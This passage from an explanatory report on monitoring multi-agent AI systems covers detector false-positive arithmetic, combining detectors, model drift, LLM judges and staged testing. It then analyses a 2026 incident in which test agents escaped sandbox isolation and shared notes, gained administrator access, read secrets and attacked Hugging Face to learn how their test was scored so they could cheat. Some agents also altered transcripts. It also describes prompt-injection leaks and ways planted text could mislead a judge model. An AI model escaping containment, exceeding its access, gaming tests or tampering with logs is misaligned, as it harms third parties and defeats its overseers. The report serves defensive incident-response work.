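The tests closest to unusual data movement are the InjecAgent attacks and He and colleagues' staged cases. On InjecAgent, XG-Guard achieved an AUC of about 99%. One staged case uses Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose group of agents. In it, a request for a summary hides code that sends data out, and SentinelAgent traced the attack from the request to the code. None of these tests checks whether an agent read more than the person who made the request was allowed to see, so they leave out the kind of privilege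 escalation in Dana's case.

Results may also be worse at Dana's company, because its agents have different jobs. Agents that discuss one question should produce similar answers, so an unusual answer is a useful warning. But even on an ordinary day, a list of customer records doesn't look much like a request or a summary, so a score based on similarity between agents might flag the records agent all the time. A model trained on the company's own traffic might classify Tuesday's request as normal, because finance makes nearly the same one every Friday.

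The detectors also work mainly from text. The clearest signs of the leak were the number of rows, the requester's permissions and whether the recipient was new, but the detectors don't consider these unless the company adds them as inputs.

### Why most alerts are false

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it is far too high for events as rare as these. Take the organisation from the section on recording, whose agents carry out 50,000 tasks a day, and suppose that 5 of them are harmful. A detector catches 95% of harmful tasks and flags 1% of harmless ones:

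```
true alerts   =      5 × 0.95 =   4.75
false alerts  = 49,995 × 0.01 = 499.95
precision     = 4.75 / (4.75 + 499.95) = 0.9%
```

The security team receives about 505 alerts a day, of which about 5 are real. Reviewing all of them at ten minutes each takes 84 hours, a full day's work for about eleven people. Most teams would soon stop reading the alerts carefully.

A better detection rate would barely help. If the detector caught every harmful task, the precision would rise from 0.94% to 0.99%. Reducing false positives makes far more difference:

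| Harmless tasks flagged | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 0.5 | 90% |

For half its alerts to be correct, the detector can flag only about one harmless task in 10,000. Stefan Axelsson explained this problem for conventional intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. Detectors for agents have the same problem because it arises in any system where attacks are rare.

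By the same arithmetic, SAIGuard's precision of 98% could fall to about 1% in a real organisation. Perhaps three messages in eight were hazardous in the test, compared with one task in 10,000 here. The false-positive rate would also be higher per task than per message. If the detector flags 1% of harmless messages independently, it flags about 5% of harmless tasks with five messages each.

Smaller organisations have fewer false alarms to check, but each alarm is no more likely to be real. If Dana's colleagues start 125 support tasks a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means one or two false alarms a day, which one person can easily check. But if a real attack happens once a year, that person will check more than 300 false alarms for each real attack.

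### What combining detectors gains

One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alert only when two detectors agree. Suppose each catches 95% of harmful tasks and flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the harmful tasks and flag 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of the harmless ones. That leaves about ten alerts a day, nearly half of them true. The organisation misses a few more attacks than it would with one detector, but it can investigate every alert.

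In practice, detectors' errors are rarely independent. Two detectors that read the same messages will probably both wrongly flag a new type of customer request or the end-of-year accounts. Suppose that when one detector flags a harmless task, the other also flags it 20% of the time instead of 1%. The combined false-positive rate is then 0.2%, which gives the team about 100 false alerts a day and a precision of only 4%.

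| Alert when | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| One detector flags the task | 500 | 0.9% |
| Both flag it, errors independent | 5 | 47% |
| Both flag it, 20% overlap in false alarms | 100 | 4% |
| Either flags it, errors independent | 995 | 0.5% |

The organisation can measure the overlap in false alarms before it buys a second detector. In a week of 350,000 harmless tasks, the first detector would flag 3,500. If the detectors' errors were independent, the second would flag about 35 of these. If it flags 700, requiring both detectors to flag a task will leave about 20 times as many false alarms as independent errors would. The overlap is likely to be smaller if the detectors use different evidence, for example if one analyses messages and the other compares database reads with the requester's permissions.

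How the scores are combined also matters. When Pan and colleagues replaced XG-Guard's method of combining its two levels with a simple average, its AUC on tool attacks fell from about 99% to about 48%, slightly worse than guessing. The score for whole messages alone achieved 91%. Averaging in the second score made the detector much worse because the two scores sometimes contradicted each other.

Using the detector on fewer tasks may be better. Suppose only 500 of the 50,000 tasks both read customer data and send something outside the organisation, and all 5 harmful tasks are among them. With the same detector, the team would get about 5 true and 5 false alerts a day. The detector would no longer cover the other 49,500 tasks, so the organisation would need fixed rules for them. The false-positive rate among the selected tasks might also exceed 1%, since they tend to be more unusual.

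### When a model or prompt changes

A detector that has learned normal behaviour can become unreliable when the agents change. A new model, or an old model with new instructions, may write longer messages or use different tools for the same task. Pan and colleagues warn that their detector could become unstable if a provider updates a model without notice. G-Safeguard was less accurate with two other models than with the one it had learned from, although most results stayed above 75%. With another two models, it was sometimes more accurate, so it is hard to predict whether a change of model will raise or lower accuracy.

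Even a small shift in scores can cause many false alarms. In the earlier example, harmless messages had a median score of 0.20 and the threshold was 0.289. If a model update raises the median to 0.27 without changing the spread, and the scores follow a bell curve, the share of harmless messages above the threshold rises from 0.13% to about 26%. A downward shift would be more dangerous, because the detector would become less sensitive without anyone noticing.

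The organisation can take a few precautions:

- Record the model and prompt version with every task, so that analysts can compare alerts before and after a change.
- Run a fixed set of harmless tasks every day and compare their scores. A sudden shift may reveal an unannounced update.
- Before a planned update, run the new version on test tasks and calculate a new threshold from them.
- Keep the fixed rules on permissions and recipients switched on throughout, since they don't depend on how a model writes.

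It should not simply let the detector retrain itself on the latest traffic whenever alerts increase. The increase might come from an attack.

### Baselines that already contain misuse

BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard all assume that their training conversations are harmless. Researchers can guarantee this when they generate the conversations themselves, but a company that trains a detector on last month's logs can't be sure the logs are harmless. If an agent was sending customer data to an outsider throughout that month, the detector may learn to treat such transfers as normal.

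A threshold based on the median gives some protection when the training data contains misuse. Suppose 90% of the training messages are harmless, with scores around 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the other 10% are misuse with a score of 0.80. A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean would be 0.81, which would miss the misuse. SAIGuard's median-based formula gives about 0.31, which would catch it.

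But the network that produces the scores was trained on the same messages. If they include enough examples of misuse, it may reconstruct those examples accurately and give them low scores. No threshold will help in that case, so the training data still needs to be checked.

The company can do that check without reading all the old logs. It can run its rules on permissions, credentials and recipients over them and leave out any task that breaks a rule. It can then list the most common combinations of requester, data source and destination, and ask the owner of each agent to explain them. A manager who sees that support tasks send data to an unknown mailbox every night should recognise the problem, even though the detector classifies it as routine.

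### Using a language model as judge

A language model can take the meaning of a request into account. If Dana asks the help agent to suggest replies to her open tickets, and the agent then requests every overdue customer, a model may well detect that the second request does not follow from the first. It can also explain its decision in words, which helps an analyst more than a numerical score such as 0.31.

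SentinelAgent relies on this ability. When it finds a suspicious path, it rechecks the agents and messages along that path with stricter settings. If it still finds nothing wrong, it asks security staff to decide. Its designers rejected the simpler approach of treating every unexpected path as an attack, because they expected too many false positives.

The judge's main weakness is that it has to read the attacker's text. The attacker who planted instructions in Dana's ticket could add a sentence telling any reviewer that the request has approval. In their evaluation of SentinelAgent, He and colleagues leave out this risk by assuming that nobody compromises SentinelAgent itself. Pan and colleagues object that defences made of language models give attackers another target and slow the system down. A judge that runs on the same model as the agents may be misled by the same text, so its errors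 would correlate with theirs.

Computing time is another reason to limit the judge's role. The large organisation logs 1.5 million events a day. Shavit's reviewing model took 3.6 seconds per review. At that speed, judging every event would take more than 62 days of computing time for each day of logs. Judging only the 505 alerts would take half an hour, but if the reviewer cleared a quarter of the false alarms, as Shavit's did, about 375 false alarms would remain.

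A company can make a judge safer by giving it no tools, showing it the request and the list of actions but not the retrieved documents, and limiting it to a few fixed answers. The company should also test the judge on old alerts that people have already classified, running each one several times because a language model may give different answers to the same case. If the judge clears an alert about harmful activity in one run out of five, an attacker who makes several attempts will probably get past it.

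### Testing with harmless staged events

A company has to test a detector on its own agents, with its own tools, permissions and routines, because published scores aren't enough to determine how well the detector will work there. *MAADBench*, a 2026 benchmark for detecting anomalies in groups of agents, is designed to be refreshable, which may keep research tests from going out of date, but it can't replace the company's own test.

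Dana's company could proceed as follows:

1. **Create safe material.** The company adds 500 invented customers to the database and sets up an outside mailbox that it controls. It blocks any mail to this mailbox that contains a real customer number. It also switches off the usual alarms on invented customers for these records, since otherwise the test would only measure those alarms.
2. **Define success in advance.** An alert counts only if it identifies the right task and arrives within a set time.
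3. **Stage different kinds of events.** They should run through the real agents at random times, mixed with normal work. The analysts should not know when they happen, but a manager must be able to stop them.
4. **Keep some events secret from whoever adjusts the detector.** Otherwise the detector may simply learn the test.
5. **Repeat the test** after every important change to a model, prompt or permission.

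The events should cover the main ways in which agents exceed their scope, as well as legitimate work that looks suspicious:

| Staged event | What it imitates | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket tells agents to mail all test customers' data outside | The leak in Dana's case | Alert |
| The same data leaves ten records at a time over several weeks | A patient attacker | Alert |
| A clerk asks for a test account that the clerk may not open | A confused deputy | Alert |
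| An agent meets a refusal and finds a false password nearby | Irregular's backup server | Alert if it uses the password |
| Finance runs the Friday list on a Tuesday | An unusual but legitimate task | No alert |

For each event, the company should record when the first excessive action happened, when the alert arrived, when somebody opened it and when data left. In Dana's case, an alert within 28 seconds of the database read could have stopped the leak if it had automatically held the mail, while a later one could only have started an investigation. The company should therefore report timely and late detections separately.

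Timing results should include missed events. Suppose the detector raises an alert within 28 seconds for 20 of 30 events, later for 7, and never for 3. An average over the 27 detected events would leave out the three misses, which are the worst failures. The median over all 30, counting each miss as longer than any detection time, is a more accurate summary.

### How much a test can prove

A detector that misses nothing in a test may still miss some attacks in use. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − m)^n. With a miss rate of 9.5% and 30 trials, this chance is still 5%. So after 30 trials with no misses, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 10%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

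| Staged events, none missed | Upper limit for the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row applies to SentinelAgent, which detected all three of its staged attacks. Even one miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate considerably. With one miss in 30, the observed miss rate is 3.3%, but the upper limit is about 15%.

These limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks the company will face. Thirty slightly different versions of the same ticket provide little more information than one. A test that uses only planted tickets also shows nothing about agents that exceed their scope without an attacker. The company should therefore report results for each kind of event separately, even though this widens the error bars.

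False alarms are much easier to measure because ordinary work provides thousands of harmless tasks. If the large organisation finds 5 false alarms among 50,000 tasks in a day, the true rate is probably between 0.003% and 0.023%. One day may not be typical, so the count should include Fridays, the end of a month and the days after a model update.

Measuring misses takes far longer. At three staged events a week, the company would need about 20 weeks to run 59 events. If a provider updates the model during that time, the earlier results will apply to a system that the company no longer runs.

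## Acting on an alert, and what happened at OpenAI in 2026

An alert is useful only if somebody works out what it means and stops the agents in time. The best-documented failure to do this is the OpenAI incident mentioned earlier. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks before, OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert about the same kind of test. Staff traced the alert to the right source but let the test continue.

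### How isolated agents came to work together

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and away from one another. The agents still needed software packages, which they fetched from Artifactory, a repository that OpenAI hosted internally.

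According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many agents used the same repository credential, which let them write files as well as read them, so they could leave notes for one another without exploiting any flaw. The notes began in May during training, when an agent needed a file it could not reach, and grew into a message board. Later, agents gained administrator access to the repository through a previously unknown flaw.

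| Date (2026) | Signal | Who or what noticed it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody mentioned | Nothing mentioned |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the repository | An internal team, at around this time, noticed messages and forbidden internet access | Nothing mentioned |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator access to the repository | Nobody mentioned | Nothing mentioned |
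| June 27 | Something was scanning the internal network | A monitoring tool; responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | The repository failed under the agents' activity | A monitoring alert on July 5; responders found the administrator access | Took the repository offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
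| July 8–10 | Agents reached the internet again, set up a new message board and found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed | Nobody mentioned | Nothing mentioned |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Nothing mentioned |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI staff | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | Accounts linked to the repository made unusual requests | A monitoring tool | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
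| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials turned up among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Responders | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

These dates come from OpenAI's own account. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research independently examined the agents' behaviour, but their review did not cover OpenAI's detection or response. However, the account is not flattering to OpenAI, which concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

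### Why the early warnings did not stop the agents

OpenAI does not explain why its on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. The alert may have seemed harmless once it was traced to ExploitGym, because a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. But the message board proved that the agents were not isolated from one another as intended, which was a reason to stop the test whatever their task was.

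On July 5, responders found an even more serious problem and repaired the repository. They removed the shared credential from new tasks and blocked the functions that agents had misused. The incident response leaders still did not recognise the message board or its importance, although other responders had identified it eight days earlier. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. The repair had fixed the known flaws but had not changed what the agents were trying to do, and shortly after midnight UTC on July 8 agents were back on the internet.

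The Axios article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The table supports this conclusion, which also fits the earlier criticism that OpenAI had the logs but did not act on them. Between late May and July 5, three groups of staff dealt with signs of trouble in the same repository. If the responders in June had searched for earlier reports about that repository, they might have treated the scan as part of a pattern.

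The response was also too slow on July 19, although the staff made the right decision this time. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. They also gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure that afternoon, before responders acted.

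### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company's own monitoring first revealed the break-in. A language model separates security signals from the daily noise, and several signals together pointed to an attack. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

Accounts of the more detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on July 27 are less favourable. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* says that the system combined the signals correctly but ranked the alert too low and did not page the on-call team. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* agrees that the rank was too low but says that the system failed to combine the signals. Hugging Face's first statement supports Hatagale on this point. Hatagale's company sells security testing, but the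 criticism fits what Hugging Face changed afterwards. The break-in took place mostly over a weekend, and a serious alert now pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

Both companies had useful alerts before the worst was over, but they failed at different points. People at OpenAI examined the alert and decided to continue, while the alert at Hugging Face did not reach the people on call quickly enough.

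### The scale of the incident

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between July 8 and July 13. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The board attracted more than 50 agents within a few hours. Agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers about two and a half days after the board was created, so an alert on any communication between supposedly isolated agents could have given OpenAI that long to respond.

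Tasks that the agents could not complete seem to have been a major cause. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. Irregular's agents behaved similarly after a refusal.

Hugging Face, the victim, could see only the agents' actions and assumed that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

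### How far the case applies to office agents

These were research agents taking a hacking test, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, also with reduced safeguards. In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions used in its products. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but it is plausible that the product software and instructions reduce the risk.

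The incident therefore provides almost no evidence about how likely Dana's agents are to attack another company. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes a UK government-backed assessment in July that found 19 cases, across 10 test runs, of agents taking unplanned actions that involved real people or organisations. Those agents were also under evaluation.

The weaknesses in OpenAI's response are more relevant to an ordinary company. Office agents also share credentials and receive tasks they cannot complete, for instance because a file is missing or a permission has expired. A tired analyst can close an alert too early after tracing it to a familiar source, although an alert from the help agent is no more reassuring than one from ExploitGym.

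### Ranking the alert

OpenAI's most severe alerts now page somebody at any hour. If the teams paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. People still have to order this pause, according to OpenAI's report, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes it as automatic. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if nobody responds.

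The new default probably matters more than the exact time limit, because responders would now need a reason to continue the test, whereas in June they apparently needed one to stop it. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, but it makes this claim in hindsight and gives no false-positive rate.

The large organisation from the previous section could not apply the 30-minute rule to all of its 505 daily alerts. It would need to rank them by the harm that could follow if the alert is correct:

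| Rank | Typical alert | First response | If nobody can explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Data has gone to an unapproved recipient, an agent has gained new rights, or isolated agents are communicating | Page somebody at any hour and hold outgoing data | Pause all linked agents after 30 minutes |
| Same day | An agent tried to exceed a limit, but the attempt failed | Pause the task | Keep it paused |
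| Routine | Unusual behaviour within everyone's permissions | Review it during working hours | Let it continue and watch for repeats |

If 10 of the 505 alerts were urgent, reviewing those 10 at ten minutes each would take 100 minutes a day, which a small team can manage. Before closing an alert, the analyst should search for earlier ones about the same agents, credentials or shared systems. A match should raise the new alert's rank, even if somebody found an innocent explanation for the earlier one.

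Dana's case is urgent because a support request led to customer data being sent to an unknown address. If finance runs its Friday list on a Tuesday, the alert is routine because the requester and recipient are both approved.

Agents can do a lot in the time even a quick decision takes. On July 11, the busiest day of the Hugging Face attack, the agents carried out 7,677 of the actions that the company later recovered, according to noze. At that average rate, they could take about 160 actions in half an hour. The 30-minute rule can therefore only limit the damage, so Dana's company still needs an automatic hold on mail to new addresses.

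### Finding everything connected to the alert

Suppose Dana's company has introduced the tokens and trace numbers described earlier but has no hold on outgoing mail. An alert naming the report agent arrives at 10:42:41, one second after the leak. If the analyst stops only that agent, the planted instructions will remain in ticket 5512 for the next agent to read.

The trace number 7f3a leads back through all six steps to Dana's request. The analyst should then look beyond this trace for:

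- other tasks in which an agent read ticket 5512
- other tickets from the same sender
- memories that any agent stored during the task
- other messages to the same outside address

A single trace may not be enough. In the OpenAI incident, the agents were working on separate tasks but were connected through a shared repository. The analyst should therefore also check which agents used the same shared folders, tickets or settings files as the agents in the trace. The list can be long, so the analyst should start with agents that wrote to these places or read something a suspicious agent had written.

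### Revoking access and halting the agents

The UK's NCSC issued interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents of this kind. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC tells organisations to make sure they can halt agents immediately, if necessary by cutting them off from the network and the model. It also warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent software. The NCSC said it was preparing formal guidance with partners to replace this advice, so a company should check for a newer version before writing its own procedure.

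Cutting the connection to the model is a reliable emergency stop, because the agents then cannot decide on further steps. It would also stop the work of everyone who uses them. Dana's company has narrower options:

| Action | What it stops | What else it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task with trace number 7f3a | Any further steps in this task | Replies to Dana's tickets |
| Hide ticket 5512 from agents | New tasks that would read the instructions | The reply to one ticket |
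| Block support requests from reaching the report agent | Another leak by the same route | Probably nothing, since no support request had used this route before |
| Suspend the report agent's outside mail | All leaks through its mail account | The finance list, if the suspension lasts until Friday |
| Suspend the records agent's account | All its reads of customer data | Every support clerk |
| Cut the connection to the model | All three agents | All work that depends on them |

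The first four actions are reasonable to take immediately. They stop the known leak with little disruption, and the company has three days to restore the report agent's mail before finance needs it. The company should suspend the records agent only if the analyst finds suspicious reads in other tasks. It should cut the connection to the model if the agents keep finding new routes or nobody can tell which agents are involved. At OpenAI, both conditions for cutting the connection were met by July 5.

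When the task is cancelled, the login service has to revoke Dana's original token, and either revoke the tokens that agents obtained with it or wait for them to expire. Dana's password is not part of the problem, and locking her out would only stop her from helping.

If an agent had reached a key that can create new credentials, the company would also have to replace that key, because replacing individual passwords does not help while the key still works. It would then have to remove whatever the agents left in shared places, including new accounts and changed settings. On July 19, agents in a separate OpenAI test found such a key among material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

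Halting every linked agent also depends on a complete inventory, including agents that do very little and are easy to overlook. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. On July 29, it found another version still running with little traffic.

### Preserving the records

Responders can destroy evidence when they restart an agent or rebuild a machine. When OpenAI took the repository offline on July 5, it kept a copy of the storage. Even so, most of the agent transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later received had small gaps, partly because the agents' environments had been reset. They also found that agents had altered small parts of some transcripts, which is another reason to keep logs where agents have no write access.

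Dana's company should pause the agents and copy their memory, messages and current context before restarting anything. It should also save the original of ticket 5512 and the outgoing email. If the data is still leaving, the company should stop that first, even if it loses some evidence. It also has to suspend automatic deletion for this trace, because it normally keeps the full text for only 30 days.

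An incident with many agents can produce more records than people can read. Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 events and says this took hours instead of days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs away from outside providers. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

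An analyst should check the results before trusting them. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the researchers could not rule out that the agents had deliberately deceived them, because the model doing the analysis had taken part in the attack. In a case as small as Dana's, the analyst can read all six log entries and the ticket in a few minutes. In a larger case, a person should at least check the entries behind any decision to restore an agent or tell customers that their data is safe.

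### Tracing where the data went

The records agent read 4,000 customer records, but the email may not have contained all of them. The log of customer numbers gives the upper limit on how many customers' details could have been in the email, and the saved email shows what was sent. If the summary named 50 customers, the attacker has details of those 50. The other 3,950 records still reached the help agent, the report agent and the company that provides the language model, so the team has to find and delete any copies that should not be there.

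The company should also search the past 90 days for smaller transfers to the same address, because the attacker may have tested the route first. A search for customer names may miss data that an agent has reworded or encoded. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs in the Hugging Face case found only about a quarter of the stolen secrets that a fuller analysis later recovered. When in doubt, the company should replace every credential that the agents could have read, even those that do not appear in a search.

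Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could trace the whole attack alone. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which relies largely on logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, when it asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation.

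OpenAI might have found out sooner. Hugging Face had announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent system, apparently built on security research software, had attacked it. OpenAI was running security tests with agents at the time, but when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, it asked about OpenAI's own data. When a supplier or partner announces such an attack, a company that uses agents should search its own agents' records for contact with the victim.

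### Telling those affected

Hugging Face announced the break-in three days after the last recorded action, before it knew whether the attackers had reached customer data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity, and informed law enforcement. By July 27, it could say that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the security tests. Announcing a break-in early and giving the findings later lets people protect themselves sooner, as long as the company states clearly in the first announcement what it does not yet know.

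Dana's company could do the same. On Tuesday, it should tell the data protection officer, the owners of the three agents, and the finance team, because its Friday list may be late. The company's lawyers can determine which authorities it has to notify and by when. After comparing the email with the log, the company should tell the customers named in the email what the attacker received, and warn them about fraudulent demands for payment, because the attacker now knows they owe money.

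The company should also explain the incident to Dana, whose name appears as the requester in every log entry.
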